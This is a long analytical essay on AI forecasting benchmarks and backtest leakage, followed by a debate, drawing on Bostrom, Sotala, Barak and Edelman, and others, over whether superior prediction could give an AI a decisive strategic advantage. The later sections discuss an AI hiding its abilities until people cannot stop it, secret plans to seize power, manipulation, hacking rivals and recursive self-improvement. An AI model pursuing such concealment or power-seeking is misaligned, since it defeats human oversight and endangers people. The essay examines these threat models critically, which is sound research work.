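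The winner, Jeffrey Liang, said he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Either the expensive parts of their systems add little, or fifty questions are too few to show what they add.

AI forecasts are also far cheaper and faster. Hindustan Times says superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A client could reasonably choose an AI even if it were slightly less accurate.

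### Superforecasters who answered in 2024

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, but the two groups have never answered the same questions at the same time. A group of 39 superforecasters made a single set of forecasts in July 2024, and the organisers have compared every new AI system with them since. Half of the benchmark's questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Software generates the other half from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.

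In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI company had publicly achieved before. In early results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data.

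The Institute acknowledged that its comparison depends on adjusting for question difficulty, and that this adjustment gets less reliable as the human forecasts get older. The scores of the leading systems are also too uncertain to show that any of them is better than the superforecasters. Only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered have been settled, yet these account for half of their overall score. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

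Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. It also argues that many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike those Good Judgment's clients ask. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these are fair criticisms of the benchmark.

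They are less convincing as evidence that humans are still well ahead. The Pros in FutureEval answered new questions and could talk to each other, but still had no clear lead. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had led every contest "by a large margin", which was true of the results available in July. The spring results, published in September, showed a gap of only 1.25 points. Good Judgment also says it hasn't found an AI that equals its superforecasters in its work for clients, but admits that the sample is small.

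None of these contests shows how AI compares with specialists on their own subject. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes experts' forecasts alongside those of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. But it has expert forecasts for only six events, far too few to show who is better.

### Can anyone beat the price they were shown?

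Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems are forecasting or mainly copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

The most thorough test of this comes from a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*. It covers 527 entries, each with at least 50 settled market questions. For every entry, Dominus subtracted the market price's average squared error from that of the entry's forecasts, so a negative result means the entry beat the market. To see how much luck could have affected the result, Dominus redrew each entry's questions at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats.

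Like the researchers who studied mutual funds, Dominus corrected for the number of tests by limiting the false discovery rate to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Two entries passed the test without the correction. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had already singled them out in public. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out in July because it was at the top of the rankings. The August test reused much of the same data, so it partly tested Cassi on the results that had put it there, a mistake that FutureEval avoids.

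The test was also slightly harder than it sounds, because ForecastBench compares entries with the market price on the day forecasts are due, which reflects ten more days of news than the price entrants saw. The later price had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the earlier one (lower is better), so an entry that copied the earlier price exactly would look slightly worse than the market. Even so, about three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than the earlier price.

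Dominus also looked at ForecastBench's basic models, which answered the same questions with and without the market price. On the benchmark's index, always forecasting 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored 70.9 by repeating it unchanged. For these models, nearly all of the apparent skill on market questions came from the price, and their own reasoning made the forecasts worse than the price alone.

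It is harder to tell whether the better systems are copying market prices. For one anonymous entry near the top, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where good independent forecasts would also be close to the price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Copying can't explain the AI systems' good results on the questions generated from data, which have no market price.

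The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market but no better and, by its own account, relied heavily on trackers of market prices for one forecast. Before the Fed cut rates at its September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were certain that it would, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% for a time.

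This is weak evidence that the superforecasters have better judgement. The Fed usually meets eight times a year, so the test covers only about 14 decisions, and Good Judgment chose which meetings to describe. Being certain improved the superforecasters' score very little in September 2025, because a forecaster who says 92% has a squared error of only 0.0064 if the event happens.

### How backtests leak answers

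The Financial Times ran a backtest, in which a system has to forecast already settled events without access to any later information. Backtests are popular because they produce hundreds of results in a day. A developer can also change the instructions and rerun the same questions as often as necessary because the AI, unlike a human forecaster, won't remember its earlier attempts.

When an AI forecaster is tested on past events, the answer may leak into its forecast. If the model was trained on text written after the event, it may reproduce the outcome instead of predicting it, and instructing it to ignore what happened doesn't work reliably. Searches can also leak the answer, because a web page dated March may have been updated in May, and search engines sometimes get the dates wrong. The Financial Times tried to prevent leaks from training data by taking account of the model's knowledge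 cutoff.

A few leaks can change which of two closely matched forecasters scores better. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. A system that would score 0.111 without leaks would score 0.108 if leaks revealed the answers to 3% of the questions. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of their search results, but that figure doesn't show how many questions were affected, since each question needs many searches and not every leak gives away the answer. In a live test on 64 markets, where leaks were impossible, the system's score was too close to the market's for the developers to tell which was better.

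Backtests can also be unfair when no answers have leaked. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported that their AI had scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions and a human crowd had scored 0.0952 (lower is better). But they had recalibrated only the AI's forecasts, and without that step it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Another researcher, Danny Halawi, found that the result didn't hold up on different questions. When developers test many versions and report only the best, that version may also have scored well by luck. The only convincing check is therefore a new set of questions that nobody can answer yet.

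### What the contests leave out

Live contests avoid leaks but can't quickly test forecasts that look years ahead. The Metaculus Cup's questions run for about four months, and the spring FutureEval questions were all settled by May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over longer periods, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to know. The one careful study of 25-year forecasts tested only humans. As an ideal experiment, Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all knowledge of recent history from an AI and then asking it to forecast what came next, but the leaks that affect backtests would make that very difficult.

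Governments and companies also need to know how their choices would change the future, which requires conditional forecasts. These give the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance that unemployment will rise if the central bank cuts interest rates. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and that they were working on a better test.

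Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to make a decision. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways that next year could go:

| Economy | Central bank | Number of cases | Unemployment rises in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Cuts rates | 36 | 18 (50%) |
| Weak | Doesn't cut | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Strong | Cuts rates | 12 | 1 (8%) |
| Strong | Doesn't cut | 48 | 6 (12.5%) |

Cutting interest rates makes unemployment less likely to rise in both weak and strong economies. But the bank mostly cuts rates when the economy is already weak, so unemployment rises in 19 of the 48 cases with a cut, or 40%, and in only 9 of the 52 without one, or 17%. A minister who saw only these two forecasts might wrongly conclude that cutting rates causes unemployment.

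A causal forecast corrects for this by keeping the mix of economies the same:

chance if the bank cuts = 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 8.3% = 25%

chance if it doesn't = 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 12.5% = 37.5%

The state of the economy is only one of many things that could affect both the bank's decision and unemployment. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but not for an AI. Astral Codex Ten says that at least one company already tries something similar. But the answer will still be wrong if an important condition is missing, and events can test only the forecast for the choice the bank actually makes. To get around this, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its true effect and compare that with the AI's forecast. Real economies are much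 more complicated than Freeciv, but the test could show whether AI systems understand the difference between the two kinds of question.

AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. These misses may all come from a single mistake. Abilities in different subjects tend to improve together, so a forecaster who underestimates the general trend will be wrong about all of them.

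Another explanation is that starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly when a technology is improving quickly. People who reasoned from one big idea, that models improve predictably as companies spend more on computing, have done better. Tetlock found the opposite among political experts, where those who relied on one big idea forecast less accurately. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute said that the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

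Projections of how soon AI would match top forecasters have done better so far. In October 2025, the Institute extended the trend on ForecastBench and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. It announced probable parity four months before the projected November date. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. That projection was for models using one standard set of instructions. The near-tie in December doesn't yet show that the projected date was too late, because that team of bots could use more elaborate harnesses.

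## Whether better prediction gives a general intelligence strategic advantage

Accurate forecasts alone can't provide strategic advantage, a lasting ability to get one's way against rivals who are trying to prevent it. A small country might forecast an invasion perfectly, months in advance, and still lose the war. AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best human teams on questions that run for a few months, and some people expect later systems to pull far ahead and use their foresight to gain strategic advantage.

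### Bostrom's strategist

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might develop. One, which he calls strategizing, is the ability to make long-term plans that achieve distant goals, even against intelligent opposition. The others are improving AI systems, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. Bostrom thinks an AI with enough of these abilities could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take control of the world.

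An AI would need to strategize to use its other abilities well. Even if it were brilliant at hacking, it would still have to decide which computers to break into and when to risk discovery. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the AI hides its abilities while it prepares and acts openly only once people can no longer stop it. To do that, it would have to keep predicting how people would react to what they saw, perhaps for years.

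Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, so his argument partly assumes that an AI could be much better than people at strategy. In some domains, an AI can't be much better than people. For example, no AI can be much better than a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because the child can already force a draw.

### How close humans are to the limit

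Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. The width of the birth canal, the energy that brain cells use and the speed of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence. It would be an odd coincidence if these restrictions had stopped it at exactly the point where more intelligence no longer helps.

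Sotala looks at how experts predict to see where an AI could improve on people. Experts recognise patterns they have met before, and in unfamiliar situations they simulate what might happen. The psychologist Gary Klein found that these mental simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps. In one example, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how the Polish economy would respond to the end of socialism. The professor's main mistake was expecting the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. Less sophisticated experts could name only two of the three variables and mostly predicted what suited their politics.

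An AI could keep track of many more causes and write its model down explicitly. After a mistake like the professor's, it could add the government's caution to the next version. Sotala thinks that even a modest improvement of this kind could go a long way. He cites the book *Superforecasting*, according to which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead, although they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. (The larger gap that Hindustan Times reported, 300 days against 60, was for discrimination alone.)

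He also argues that the limits of prediction depend on who is predicting. Weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists worked out which measurements mattered. An AI might likewise work out what to measure in subjects that now seem impossible to predict. Even if nobody can foresee an extraordinary event such as the September 11 attacks, a good forecaster can still predict how governments will respond to it.

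Sotala cites a long-running study of exceptionally talented young people as evidence that more intelligence keeps helping. Among those in the top 1% for ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected for one-in-10,000 ability, 19% did. This is good evidence about invention, where people can test their ideas, but it doesn't show that the same people would be better at planning a war or running a country.

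Learning is also a problem, because experts improve only with quick, clear feedback. Sotala replies that an AI could get it from records, as chess players do when they guess a grandmaster's next move and then look it up. The internet contains enough recorded conversation for an AI to practise predicting what people will say. It has records of far fewer invasions and currency collapses, so an AI would have much less material for learning grand strategy.

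Sotala imagined an AI that would split a question into possibilities, research them in parallel and combine the results. Cassi's system now works much like this. So far, such methods haven't beaten the best human teams by the large margin that Sotala's argument allows.

### Adapting instead of foreseeing

Sotala doesn't think any AI could make a plan that covered every possibility. He expects an AI's advantage to come from adapting to surprises faster than its opponents do, as a chess expert beats a novice without planning the whole game in advance.

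Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and each has a 90% chance of going as expected. If the planner has to commit to all 50 in advance, the chance of success is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose the planner notices each failure and can try that step once more, again with a 90% chance. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance for the whole plan is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

The second planner is no better at prediction than the first. But the example assumes that a failed step does no lasting damage. If the plan is a secret attempt to seize power, the first failure may alert everyone and prevent a second try.

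### A human chief executive with AI advisers

The best-known argument that foresight would not give an AI a strategic advantage is *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but argue that an AI trying to gain power would face people who had powerful AI tools of their own.

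Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals, whose results people can judge on their own merits, from long-term ones. Choosing the shares that will do best next week is a short-term goal, while choosing a strategy to maximise a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. The AI firm would have a big strategic advantage only if its AI could find excellent plans that no adviser could explain to a human. In chess, sacrificing a queen can be such a plan, because the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. They doubt that plans like this work in business, where unexpected events soon make most of any such tree irrelevant.

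Their main premise is that superior information processing helps less as the prediction horizon grows. In an invented example, a company's market share moves 10% of the way back to its average each month, while random shocks push it up and down. Someone who knows today's share exactly can predict the share *h* months ahead with an *R*² of 0.81ʰ. A human with only a rough estimate of today's share achieves 60% of that *R*².

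| Months ahead | Best possible *R*² | Human's *R*² | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 24 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The perfect forecaster has a large edge in predicting market share a month ahead but almost none two years ahead. This result depends on the market share returning to its average. Economies and technologies can keep growing for decades, and someone who recognises such a trend early may gain more from it every year. People can extend a trend line too, as Barak and Edelman could point out, but the trend in AI has repeatedly surprised forecasters.

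AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) agrees that extra intelligence often brings smaller gains in chaotic or complex situations, but argues that the best rules of thumb for them may still be very hard to find. It says that people with narrow AI tools probably could not compete effectively with a superintelligence, and that Barak and Edelman's argument gives a reason to expect a smaller gap between the two but does not show that the gap is close to zero.

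### What Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman support their view with Swedish army tests of cognitive ability. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors scored 1.2 and economists 1.0, although they earned less. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

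That would follow only if intelligence were nearly all that mattered. Suppose a company picks the best person in a thousand on the total of four equally important, unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence. Those picked would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 1.6 on intelligence. Most would be well below the top 0.1% in intelligence, even though it matters as much as each of the other traits. The Swedish executives scored below even that average, so intelligence may count for less than the other traits, or companies may choose less carefully.

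Doctors were also selected largely on grades, which measure something close to what the army tested. And the data cover only the range of human ability. If we studied a thousand people between 1.6 and 2 metres tall, we could find that height matters little in some sport, but we still wouldn't know how someone four metres tall would do.

### Whether human teams can keep up

Barak and Edelman's argument also depends on human leaders with AI tools remaining competitive. One reason for optimism is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. People took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but students can now learn it in a few years. An AI adviser might therefore be able to explain a strategy that no human could have invented.

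Chess is a less encouraging precedent, which they mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, humans working with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer contributed anything. Business and politics are less suited to calculation than chess, so people may remain useful for longer. But requiring a leader to read and approve every decision could still be a serious handicap against a rival whose AI acts within minutes.

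Another argument is that long plans are hard to learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gets a reward if they work. If every step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of attempts will survive ten steps, but only 0.6% will survive a hundred, so the system rarely gets a useful signal about long plans. Developers can return to an earlier position in a chess game and try again, but they can't do that with a company or a war.

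When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. AI companies have since used it to train language models that reason at length, so that part of their essay is out of date. But, as they would have expected, much of this training uses mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. It is still unclear how well the resulting skills carry over to decisions that take years to judge.

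Even if Barak and Edelman are right about long-range strategy, an AI could gain power through short-range skills, such as breaking into its rivals' computers. Barak and Edelman reply that people could use AI to build software with mathematically proven security. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly defenders adopted such software, which has little to do with forecasting.

### Chaos as a ceiling on skill

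Heninger and Johnson argue that intelligence is much less useful wherever success depends on a chaotic system, because planning requires prediction and no amount of intelligence can predict such a system for long. AI Impacts compares three games. People are already nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, and computers have far surpassed them at chess, but neither people nor computers can plan a pinball shot beyond a few bounces.

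The argument from chaos works well against stories in which an AI confined to a computer gains control of secret factories through a long chain of events, starting with a remark that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous because somewhere along the chain the result would depend on something chaotic.

Human brains may set a similar limit. Some networks of neurons are chaotic, so small differences grow substantially in less than a second. If this affects behaviour, even a very accurate copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. An AI then couldn't try a thousand speeches on the copy and be sure the best one would work on the person. Heninger and Johnson think this might make people harder to manipulate, although they acknowledge that nobody knows how chaotic the brain is as a whole.

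Manipulation doesn't require very precise prediction. Confidence tricksters succeed without simulating their victims' neurons, and AI systems have already raised more money from donors than professional canvassers. Barak and Edelman compare social manipulation to persuading a dog to give up a bone, where being much cleverer helps little. But a person can offer the dog chicken, which is a better plan than another dog would think of.

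A bigger weakness of the argument is that people face the same chaos. If it made planning useless, nobody could build a railway or win an election. A good deal must therefore be predictable despite chaos, and the argument doesn't show whether humans have already learned to predict most of it. Weather forecasts kept improving for decades, even though chaos limits them to about two weeks ahead. The limit for political forecasts could be just beyond what the best human forecasters can do, or far beyond it.

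### Plans that don't need a forecast

A planner can also avoid relying on things nobody can predict. A general who doesn't know where the enemy will attack can keep troops in reserve near a railway junction. A company that can't forecast the price of oil can sign a contract that fixes the price. Good pinball players keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table. An AI that predicts crises no better than people do might still be better at finding plans that would survive most of them.

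Control can also replace prediction. Suppose a government wants to keep its currency at a target value, but random events push the currency up or down by one unit a day. After 100 days without intervention, the currency will typically have drifted √100 = 10 units from the target. If the government returns it to the target every morning, the currency will typically be off by only one unit, even though the government can't predict the next day's movement. If the government corrects it every four days, the error will grow to about two units between corrections.

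Frequent correction also works in systems where errors grow exponentially. A broomstick balanced on a hand starts to fall at the slightest tilt, and nobody could work out in advance how to move the hand for the next five minutes. But people can keep it upright for that long by watching it and correcting each tilt while it is small. The prediction horizon limits how long they can wait between corrections, but they can keep the broomstick up for much longer than that. Similarly, AI Impacts says that people may be able to influence the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their methods every day as new errors grew.

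*Prediction: The Long and Short of It* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) shows mathematically that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones to people who can adjust their plans over time. This can hold even if adjustments are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. An AI seeking power could therefore gain more from a good forecast of next week and the ability to react quickly than from a vague forecast of the next decade.

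But Millner and Heyen's decision-maker is adjusting to a changing environment, not to an opponent. A rival government can counter its moves, and if both react quickly, their efforts may cancel out. Control also requires already having some power, however good the forecast. A central bank can push its currency back towards a target because it has reserves to spend, and a large video platform can steer its viewers because it chooses what to recommend.

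### Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many fields much of the error cannot be eliminated and people already perform close to the limit. They therefore expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams using simple software tools. They expected the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

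Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, the bot team and the Pro Forecasters were almost exactly level. The margin of error allows for a bot lead of about six points, which would mean giving 64% to outcomes the Pros gave 60%, and few people would call that a meaningful difference. But the bots had been about 20 points behind a year earlier, so they may simply be on their way past the Pros. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots' progress should now slow sharply. A bot lead of 10 or 20 points over several contests would be strong evidence against them, particularly if it held for the political questions alone.

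The record on persuasion is harder to interpret. AI has outperformed trained humans at persuading people to donate to charity, but it is debatable whether donating is against one's own interest, so the result doesn't clearly refute the prediction.

Even if AI only ever matched human forecasters in accuracy, it would still be much faster and cheaper. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions a year for which a good forecast would be worth $500 each. It would not pay superforecasters $10,000 per forecast, but AI forecasts at $5 each would bring it a net gain of $495,000 a year. It could also get them in minutes, while there was still time to act. But its competitors can buy the same forecasts, and competition may then pass most of the gain on to customers.

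### Many small contests

Outside markets too, a small edge can be worth a great deal to someone who can use it repeatedly. Suppose two rivals compete in 101 equally important, independent contests, such as bids for contracts. Better forecasting gives one of them a 55% chance of winning each. The chance that this rival wins at least 51 is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, added up from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101

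where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* contests out of 101. The total is about 84%. The better forecaster expects to win about 55.6 contests, with a standard deviation of 5, so ending up with 50 or fewer would take fairly bad luck. If everything depends on a single contest, such as one decisive battle, the chance remains 55%.

These figures no longer hold if the forecaster's mistakes are correlated. Suppose every bid relies on the same assumption, such as that interest rates will stay low. The forecaster has a 65% chance of winning each contest if the assumption is right and a 45% chance if it is wrong. The two cases are equally likely, so the average chance is still 55%.

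| Number of contests | Chance of winning most, independent errors | Chance of winning most, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 61% |
| 101 | 84% | 58% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 50% |

When the contests share an assumption, playing more of them eventually makes things worse. After 1,001 contests, the result depends almost entirely on whether the assumption was right. As with Priya's bets, a weak connection is enough to cause this, since the correlation between the results of any two contests here is only 0.04. An AI that makes thousands of decisions for a government or company could easily have a mistaken assumption that affects all of them, much as the leading forecasters, human and AI, all underestimated AI progress.

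Rivals can remove the leader's advantage by getting the same AI. Both sides then have an even chance of winning each contest and of winning most of the 101. If rivals close only half the gap, so that the leader wins 52.5% of contests instead of 55%, the leader's chance of winning most of them falls from 84% to 69%. Forecasting ability seems to spread quickly. The bot that won the Metaculus Cup was cheap to build and used language models that others could also buy. A company that kept a much better model to itself might hold its lead for longer.

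### Starting from a weak position

Winning most contests isn't the same as gaining power, because a weak competitor may run out of resources first. Suppose the rivals have *N* units of money between them and each contest is for one unit. They continue until one of them has everything. If the better forecaster starts with *a* units and wins each contest with probability *p*, the chance of ending up with everything is

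(1 − *r*ᵃ) / (1 − *r*ᴺ), where *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

Suppose two sides hold 20 units in total and bet one unit at a time until one side has them all. A forecaster who wins each bet with probability *p* = 0.55 has an 88% chance of winning everything if they start with ten units, and a 19% chance if they start with one. The 19% is nearly four times the 5% chance they would have without an edge, but a forecaster who starts with one unit will still probably lose, usually early on.

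Smaller stakes help the better forecaster, because more contests are needed to decide the outcome and luck matters less over many contests. If each contest were for half a unit, the forecaster who started with one unit would have a 33% chance of winning overall. A patient AI would therefore prefer many small contests, while a stronger opponent who suspected that it was the worse forecaster should try to decide the outcome in a few large ones.

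Opponents could also refuse to deal with a better forecaster, or unite against it. Traders stop dealing with people who always seem to know more than they do, and countries form alliances against a neighbour that keeps winning. Even without such a reaction, a forecaster can make only limited profits in a market, because every strategy stops being profitable once its own trades are large enough to move prices against it.

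### When a lead would last

Better prediction is most likely to produce a lasting lead in work made up of many small, separate decisions with quick results. A shipping company with a better forecasting system could use it to set thousands of prices and routes a week. It would soon find out which forecasts were wrong, and one mistake would rarely ruin it. It already has the ships to act on its forecasts. But the lead would last only until competitors could buy or copy the system.

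A government considering a war is in nearly the opposite position. It may get only one chance, and the result may depend on foreign leaders who haven't yet decided what to do. The enemy will react to every move. A much better forecaster might still be valuable, because it could advise against the war or find a way to get most of what the government wants without one. But it wouldn't give the government a reliable way to defeat its rivals.

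In cases between these, the outcome depends largely on whether the leader can turn early gains into a larger edge. AI research may allow this, because many of its experiments are quick and easy to score. A developer whose AI was slightly better at predicting which experiments would work could use it to build a better AI, then repeat the process before competitors caught up. This would combine strategizing, as Bostrom describes it, with his idea of an AI that improves AI systems, and it wouldn't require anyone to foresee world events years ahead.

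Barak and Edelman expect such improvement to run into limits, since a given amount of data and computing power may only get a system so far. If they are right, the developer would also have to keep acquiring more chips and electricity. Competitors want those too, and would notice someone buying them on a huge scale.
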